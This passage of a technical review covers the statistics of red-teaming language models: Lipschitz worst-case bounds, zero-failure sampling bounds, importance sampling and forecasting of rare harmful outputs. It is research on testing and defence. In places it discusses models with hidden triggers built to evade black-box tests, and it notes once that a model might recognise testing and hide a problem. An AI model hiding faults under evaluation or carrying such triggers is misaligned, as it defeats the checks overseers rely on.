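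Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with an artificial map of 576 cells. They generated the severities from a few smooth peaks and random noise, so they knew the true value for every cell. MAP-Elites explored the map by moving one cell at a time. At several points during the search, they lowered the severity of every cell it had reached to 0.017 and recorded the highest remaining severity as a share of the original maximum.

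| Evaluations | Cells reached | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

The worst severity among the unreached cells fell more slowly than the share of cells unreached. It didn't fall between 55% and 82% coverage, and at 96% it was ten times the value of about 0.06 that a proportional fall would give. At 99.8%, only one cell was left, with a severity of 0.149.

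The test illustrates the arithmetic and isn't evidence about any language model. It is also far easier than a real search, because one visit revealed a cell's exact severity and the repair always worked. Shihab and Afrin retrained a real reward model on the exploits they had found, then attacked it again. The average score increase fell by 57% to 72%, depending on the run, but the largest increase fell by only 36% to 47%.

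### A bound based on distance

A limit on the worst case needs an assumption about the prompts between the tested ones. The usual choice is the Lipschitz condition, under which severity $s$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$:

$$|s(x) - s(y)| \le L\, d(x,y)$$

It also needs the *covering radius* $r$, the largest distance from any possible prompt to the nearest tested one. If no tested prompt has a severity above $\varepsilon$, then for every prompt

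$$s(x) \le \varepsilon + L r$$

The bound holds because every prompt is within $r$ of some tested prompt with severity at most $\varepsilon$, and severity can rise by at most $Lr$ over that distance.

For example, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, $L = 2$, and a severity above 0.5 counts as a failure. A tester tries prompts at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and all have a severity of at most 0.1. The prompt furthest from its nearest test is at 1, so $r = 0.3$ and the limit is $0.1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 0.7$, which doesn't rule out a failure. If the three tests are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 instead, and the severities are still at most 0.1, then $r$ is 1/6 and the limit is about 0.43, which rules out failures everywhere on the line.

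Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on their 25-cell map, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and an estimated $L$ of 0.46. The distance between two kinds of edit was at least 1. Testing the 20 worst cells included no cells from one kind of edit, so $r$ was 1 and the limit was 0.48. Testing all 25 cells reduced $r$ to 0 and the limit to 0.02. Under the same distance, testing only the middle size of each kind, five cells in total, would give $r = 0.5$ and a limit of 0.25, which is lower than the limit from the 20 worst cells.

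Shihab and Afrin stress that none of these figures is a guarantee, for five reasons:

- The calculation gave a severity of zero to cells where the search had found no exploit.
- The value of $L$ was the largest ratio they observed, and the true one could be higher.
- The distance compared cells and ignored differences between edits in the same cell.
- They used exploit coverage in place of robustness coverage.
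- They had no limit on how much retraining could worsen other cells.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

Language models rely on *self-attention*, an operation that updates the numbers for each token based on the other tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard version has no finite $L$ if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A real model may still have a finite $L$, because its vocabulary is limited. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) points out that bounded inputs give a finite constant, which grows with the square root of the text's length.

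A finite constant can still be too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers could double a difference between two inputs, the whole model could multiply it by $2^{32}$, or about 4 billion. These constants also apply to distances between the target model's own token vectors, but a black-box tester measures distance with a different model's embeddings, and a pass-or-fail judge adds discontinuities.

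Tests with reworded questions give a more direct idea of $L$. *PSF-Med* (2026) collected 158 cases where MedGemma 4B, a medical model that reads images, changed its yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray when the question was reworded. Each question and its rewording had a similarity above 0.95, so their distance was below 0.05. At least one of the two answers must be wrong. If a wrong answer has a severity of 1 and a correct one 0, severity changes by 1 over a distance of less than 0.05, so $L$ must be above 20. Even if every tested prompt had a severity of 0, the covering radius would have to be below 0.025 to keep the limit below 0.5.

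According to *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), only 0.16% of pairs in the standard test set produced such a change. This low rate is reassuring about typical behaviour, but $L$ depends on the worst pair, so a single pair is enough to push it above 20.

For the same reason, a stable average isn't evidence of a small $L$. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in the average behaviour of four models on 262 reworded prompts, but many changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording Spanish versions of school science questions changed a small model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, even though 126 answers went from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong.

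*Manifold of Failure* estimates a much lower $L$ for Llama-3-8B, 6.75. If this estimate applies to distances on the map, testing the centre of every cell would give $r \approx 0.028$ and add only about 0.19 to $\varepsilon$. But the map has just two axes, and the paper acknowledges that this loses information. Two prompts can be equally indirect and claim equal authority but ask about different things, and the model may fail on only one of them. In that case, their distance on the map is 0 but their severities differ, so no finite $L$ can satisfy the condition.

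The value of $\varepsilon$ is uncertain too. Because responses vary between runs, a prompt's severity has to be something like a failure probability, estimated from repeated responses. Shihab and Afrin show that if every estimate is within $\nu$ of the true severity, the limit becomes $\varepsilon + \nu + Lr$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the highest estimate. If the judge misses a type of failure entirely, $\nu$ can be as large as 1, and then the limit doesn't exclude any severity.

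### The number of tests for a small radius

Adding axes to the map makes it less likely that very different prompts share a position, but it also makes the map much harder to cover. If each axis runs from 0 to 1 and each cell is 0.1 wide, a map with $D$ axes has $10^{D}$ cells. Two axes give 100 cells, and 20 axes give $10^{20}$. A budget of 15,000 queries is enough to test every cell once with four axes, but not with five.

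The radius also grows with the number of axes. The furthest point from a cell's centre is a corner, at a distance of

$$r = \frac{w\sqrt{D}}{2}$$

where $w$ is the cell's width. With cells 0.1 wide, $r$ is 0.07 for two axes and 0.22 for 20, so even $10^{20}$ tests would leave gaps three times as large as 100 tests do in two dimensions. Getting back to a radius of 0.07 with 20 axes would take $10^{30}$ cells. A grid isn't the most efficient arrangement, but comparing volumes shows that any arrangement would need more than $10^{24}$ tests.

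Embeddings have far more than 20 dimensions. Real prompts probably don't fill the whole space, so the effective number of dimensions may be much lower, but even ten dimensions would give $10^{10}$ cells of width 0.1.

A tester who uses only a few axes can keep the radius small, but prompts that share a position may then behave differently, which would violate the Lipschitz condition. Adding enough axes to separate those prompts makes the condition more plausible, but it also makes the radius too large for the limit to be useful.

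### What black-box testing cannot rule out

Without an assumption such as the Lipschitz condition, no black-box search can prove that a model never fails. Suppose a search has tested a million prompts and found no failures. A second model could fail on any one of the untested prompts and otherwise behave exactly like the first. The search would have received the same responses from both models, so its results can't show which one it tested.

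Choosing prompts adaptively doesn't help. The search picks each prompt based on earlier responses, which are the same for both models, so both models would get the same prompts. For models with random output, the argument applies to the probabilities of the responses.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) extends this from one failing prompt to a set of them. It considers models that fail only on a hidden set of triggers, chosen so that every new query has the same small probability $p$ of hitting one, whatever the earlier responses were. The chance of finding a trigger within $m$ queries is at most $mp$. If one prompt in a million is a trigger, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding one, however the search picks them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, one can also build models with hidden triggers that no efficient black-box test can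 find.

These results concern the worst case. Srivastava's triggers are scattered as if at random, so the neighbours of one trigger are no more likely than other prompts to be triggers. Semantic exploration assumes that failures cluster, and real failures often do. But finding clusters doesn't show that the remaining failures also cluster, because a search is most likely to miss isolated failures.

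Triggers that are rare in a test can be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a model tested on prompts that contain almost no abusive language. Some users may write abusively most of the time, so most of their prompts would fall in a part of the prompt space that the test barely covered.

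## Statistical guarantees about failures not found

No black-box test can show that a model never fails, but a random sample can limit how often it fails. Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently from a fixed distribution, and none of them causes a failure. If the failure rate were $p$, each draw would pass with probability $1-p$, and all of them would pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester can rule out any rate that makes this probability 5% or less:

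$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. The table gives some exact values from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The last column is for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

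| Failure rate to rule out | Draws needed without a failure | Chance of no failures in 520 draws at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

The 95% confidence describes the procedure. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, a tester who draws 299 prompts has at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures and wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1%. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how plausible high rates were before the test.

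In the toy pool, where the failure rate is 0.1%, 299 random draws have a 74% chance of containing no failures. The tester would then correctly report a rate below 1%, although the pool contains 100 failures.

If some draws fail, the *Clopper-Pearson method* extends the same reasoning. The upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. With one failure in 299 draws, for example, the limit is about 1.6%, compared with 1% when there are none.

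### What the bound covers

The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Kaur used embeddings to compare AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The average similarity was 0.19 within the test sets but 0.055 between a test prompt and a real query. Finding no failures on either test set therefore doesn't bound the failure rate in ordinary use. The test sets may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

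The bound also depends on the judge. If the judge catches only a share $c$ of failures, a sample with no flags limits the rate of caught failures to $p$ and the true rate to $p/c$. With a judge that misses half of all failures, 299 draws without a flag therefore rule out a true rate above 2% rather than 1%.

Finally, the draws have to be independent. Many test sets contain families of prompts written from the same template, and prompts in a family tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average family size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

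A tester also has to keep track of whether failures are counted per prompt or per response. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early chatbot. Claude 2 gave a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were rated this way, so the failure rate per response is unknown.

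### Certification over a prompt distribution

A guarantee for a stated distribution of prompts is more useful if the distribution is specified precisely enough for a program to sample from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such specifications. The tester describes a graph linking related concepts or questions, and gives rules for drawing random parts of the graph and turning them into prompts. The program draws prompts independently, and a judge marks the responses. The Clopper-Pearson method then gives a confidence interval for the probability of acceptable behaviour.

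One example, which Chaudhary and colleagues adapted from earlier work, tests whole conversations. Its graph links harmful questions that have similar embeddings. The program draws a random path through the graph and asks the model the questions along it in order. A conversation fails if any reply is harmful. The bound applies to whole conversations because they are independent of one another, unlike the questions within them.

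This use of embeddings keeps the guarantee intact. The embeddings determine which conversations are possible, but the target model's replies don't affect which path the program draws next.

In a test with adversarial prompts, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. In another test, the image-reading model Qwen-VL had at most a 10% chance of responding safely to driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. Both certificates show that a model is unsafe on a particular distribution of inputs. A certificate of safety would also apply only to the distribution tested, so a good result for right turns in the rain would not show that the model is safe for left turns in snow.

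### Why an adaptive search doesn't fit the formula

The calculation raises $1-p$ to the power $n$. This is valid only if every query has the same chance $p$ of failing, whatever happened before. An adaptive search breaks this condition in two ways.

First, the search changes the distribution of its queries. Suppose that 5% of prompts fail, all of them about drug doses. A search starts with geography questions, and following the ones the judge scores highest leads it to more geography questions. After 299 queries without a failure, the formula would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, although the true rate is 5%. Repeating the search from the same starting point would give the same wrong answer nearly every time, so the actual confidence would be close to zero.

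Second, each query depends on earlier ones. Suppose a search draws its first prompt at random and then makes 298 near-copies that all behave like the original. If the overall failure rate is 1%, each query on its own still has a 1% chance of failing. But the chance of no failures in 299 queries is 99%, instead of 5% for independent queries, because the search has in effect tested one prompt.

Proving that a failure rate is *at least* a certain size is easier, because a confirmed failure counts however the search found it. If a local search finds 20 different failures in the toy pool, then at least 20 of the 100,000 prompts fail, or 0.02%. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the possible responses to a single prompt. They steer the model towards harmful responses and add up the probabilities that the unsteered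 model gives to the ones they find. However badly the steering works, the total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful response. The total isn't an upper bound on that probability, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

### A fresh random sample

The simplest way to recover an upper limit is to draw a new random sample after the search and apply the formula to that sample alone. The search can be as adaptive as the tester likes, as long as its results don't influence which prompts the sample contains. The tester should fix the distribution, the judge and the sample size in advance. If the developer then retrains the model on failures from the sample, a guarantee for the new model requires another sample.

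*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this arrangement in a search for good instructions for a model that screens out malicious inputs. The researchers divide their labelled examples into three separate parts. The search uses the first part to generate candidate instructions. The researchers use the second to calculate an upper limit on the share of attacks each candidate misses, which helps them choose between candidates, and the third for the final evaluation.

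Choosing between candidates on one sample needs a further correction. If each of 20 limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher. Dividing the 5% equally among the candidates keeps the overall risk at 5%, but raises the number of draws without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of 1% from 299 to 597.

An earlier search can help a developer reduce the failure rate, but showing that the rate is below 1% still takes a fresh sample of at least 299 draws.

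### Known selection probabilities

A tester who knows how likely the search was to choose each prompt can reweight the results, a technique called *importance sampling*. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the identity

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[x \text{ fails}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right]$$

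Here $P(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ in the original distribution and $Q(x)$ is its probability under the search. The last factor is 1 if the model fails on the prompt and 0 if it passes. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely under the search as in the original distribution, a failure on it counts as 1/1,000 of a failure.

For example, suppose a search of the toy pool has found one cluster and has 1,000 queries left. Before each query it flips a coin. On heads it draws from the 50 prompts in the cluster's neighbourhood, and on tails from the whole pool. About 200 queries fail, so the raw failure rate is 20%. But failures in the neighbourhood have a weight of about 0.001, while those elsewhere have a weight of 2. On average there are 200 of the former and 0.4 of the latter, which gives

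$$\frac{200 \times 0.001 + 0.4 \times 2}{1{,}000} = 0.001$$

This is the true rate of 0.1%, but the estimate from a single search can be far off. A search has a 67% chance of finding no failures outside the neighbourhood, in which case the estimate is only 0.02%. If it finds one, the estimate is 0.22%. The estimate is right on average but too low most of the time, because clusters that the search hasn't found contribute only through rare failures with large weights.

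The tester must know $Q(x)$ for every prompt that fails, and the search must have some chance of choosing any prompt that could fail. The coin flip guarantees both, unlike most searches in which a language model writes the prompts.

The coin flip also gives a bound when the search finds no failures. Half of the queries are drawn at random from the whole pool, so if the pool's failure rate is $p$, each query has at least a $p/2$ chance of failing, whatever the earlier results were. A run of 598 queries without a failure would therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence. That is twice as many queries as purely random sampling needs, because the guarantee comes entirely from the random half.

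### Independent repeats of the campaign

As a third solution, Kaur suggests counting an entire adaptive campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has then run one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

The zero-failure bound now limits the chance that a *campaign* finds a failure. After five campaigns that find none, that chance could still be as high as 45%, and ruling out a 5% chance would take 59 campaigns without a failure. Neither result directly limits the share of prompts that fail. To draw conclusions about the model, the tester also needs to know how often similar campaigns find failures in safe and unsafe models.

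Call the chance that a campaign finds a failure $q_1$ for an unsafe model and $q_0$ for an acceptably safe one. The value of $q_0$ needn't be zero, because a safe model may have rare failures and the judge may make mistakes. The evidence from a campaign that finds nothing, measured in bits, is

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

If $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, the campaign finds nothing in 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. A null result is therefore nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. This is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe, where each bit doubles the odds. A tester who had considered safe and unsafe equally likely should now give a 10% probability that the model is unsafe.

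If both rates are 0.9, a null result is equally likely for safe and unsafe models, so it provides no evidence. With $q_0 = 0.85$, five null results together provide only 2.92 bits, less than one result from the first campaign. Kaur's rates are illustrative and don't describe any real procedure. They show why a high success rate on unsafe models isn't enough to make a null result reassuring.

To estimate $q_1$, a tester can run the campaign on a reference model known to have the problem. Developers often build such models, according to Kaur, but hardly ever report how often their tests detect the problem. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be safe. A target model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide the problem, in which case the reference model would make the campaign look more sensitive than it is.

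Repeated campaigns can also share blind spots. Suppose each campaign wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, and $q_1$ is 0.9 because the method always detects nine of ten equally common kinds of unsafe model and never detects the tenth. If the campaigns were fully independent, five null results would be 59,049 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. With the shared blind spot, an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing all five campaigns, compared with 59% for a safe model. The five results then provide about 2.6 bits of evidence, less than a single null result does. Changing the random seed doesn't help if every campaign uses the same embedding and judge.

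The same measure applies to ordinary test sets. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the result favours a failure rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 0.38 bits. It would take about 4,400 clean results to match the 3.17 bits from the first campaign. The same 520 clean results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by 3.8 bits. Even with one failure, they would favour 0.5% by 2.8 bits, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts.

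### Estimating undiscovered failure modes

A random sample also contains information about failure modes it missed. If it has many failure modes that appear only once, there are probably others that happened not to appear. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, makes this precise:

$$\Pr(\text{next draw shows a new failure mode}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

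where $f_1$ is the number of failure modes seen exactly once in $n$ draws.

Suppose 2,000 random prompts produce 12 failures. In five the model confuses units, in three it ignores a negation, and the other four each have a different cause. Then $f_1 = 4$, and the chance that the next prompt reveals a new failure mode is about $4/2{,}000 = 0.2\%$. The overall failure rate is about 0.6%, so about a third of future failures would be of a kind the tester hasn't seen.

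This works because each result is as random as the next draw. If we set aside each of the 2,000 results in turn, the remaining 1,999 lack its failure mode in exactly four cases, because four failure modes appeared only once. So 4 in 2,000 is also a good estimate of the chance that the next draw shows a new failure mode.

The estimate doesn't give the number of undiscovered failure modes. The 0.2% could come from one mode that affects 1 prompt in 500, or from 2,000 modes that each affect 1 prompt in a million. The estimate depends on how the tester groups failures. If the five unit errors counted as five separate failure modes, $f_1$ would be 9 and the estimate would rise to 0.45%.

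Böhme (2018) brought this approach to software testing in *STADS*. A *fuzzer* is a program that tests software on huge numbers of generated inputs, and Böhme compared its discoveries to an ecologist's discovery of species. A species can be a bug or a part of the code that an input reaches, so a tester can estimate the remaining risk even when the fuzzer hasn't found any bugs. Counting bugs alone would give an estimate of zero in that case.

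Adaptive search biases the estimate because it changes how often each failure mode appears. If each cluster in the toy pool is one failure mode, a local search that has just finished its first cluster has found that mode 20 times in about 1,050 queries. This makes $f_1 = 0$, so the estimate is zero, but a random prompt still has a 0.08% chance of causing a failure in one of the other four clusters. A random sample of the same size that contained one failure would give an estimate of 0.095%, close to the true value.

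The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high if it is computed from an archive that keeps one failure per cell. Such an archive discards repeats, so every failure mode in it may appear only once. Applying Good-Turing to a random sample avoids both errors.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

The zero-failure bound treats every pass alike, but some prompts that pass are much closer to failing than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses this difference to make predictions for deployments with many more prompts than the test. The paper measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour.

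Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how the maximum probability grows with the number of prompts.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-b}$$

and estimates $C$ and $b$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose that $Q(100)$ is 0.0001 and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 0.001. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 3.89 at 100,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt is therefore $e^{-3.89}$, or about 2%.

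To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several Claude models from 2024, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one particular harmful text, because the model's probability for a given text takes little compute to calculate.

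The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical model. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates of the risk, which give false reassurance, made up 34% of the method's forecasts and 72% of the simpler model's.

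A smaller experiment sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

The forecasts can also help a tester allocate a search budget. In 223 comparisons, the researchers used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing test prompts. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

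Unlike the zero-failure bound, a forecast has no guaranteed error rate. It depends on ten prompts, which may not be typical of the extremes, and on the assumption that the trend continues. The researchers never tested a deployment more than 1,000 times as large as the test set. They also assumed that the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, so the forecasts don't cover users who adapt their requests to the model's replies.

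### Estimating very low probabilities

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied failures that are too rare for random sampling to find. They tested methods for estimating the probability that a language model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They used small models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial distributions of inputs, such as random English words. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

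One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects the results by importance sampling. The other doesn't need to find any such input. Its best method records the model's internal state for many inputs and splits each state into two parts, one of which is closely related to the chosen token. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial states. The share of these states that produces the token is the estimate of the token's probability. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

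Both groups did better than random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton still argue for more work on methods that don't search. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers.

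Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise Wu and Hilton's earlier comparison. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know. Without the adjustment, a tester who gets an estimate of zero can't tell whether the failure is extremely rare or the search was unsuccessful.

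Their own method divides one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be divided into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token and generates similar ones. Its estimates were less biased than those from the older method, which combines parts of states and usually gave estimates that were too high, but its errors varied more from token to token. Someone mainly worried about underestimating a risk might therefore prefer the older method.

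Both studies used the same tiny models and single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates don't certify safety, partly because there may be no text that produces the internal states they generate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a harmful response to a given request in chat models including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The method requires white-box access because it changes the model's internal state to make harmful responses more common. It then samples from the altered model and reweights each response by its probability under the original. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

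They also had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but they often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. So an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk from a request that users can phrase in many ways.

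To predict the risk from new prompts, Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest probabilities of a harmful response among the other 70%, with good results. They counted any response that the judge considered harmful, whereas most experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used a single fixed text. But they describe splitting the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts. Forecasting the risk from entirely new requests would be a harder test.
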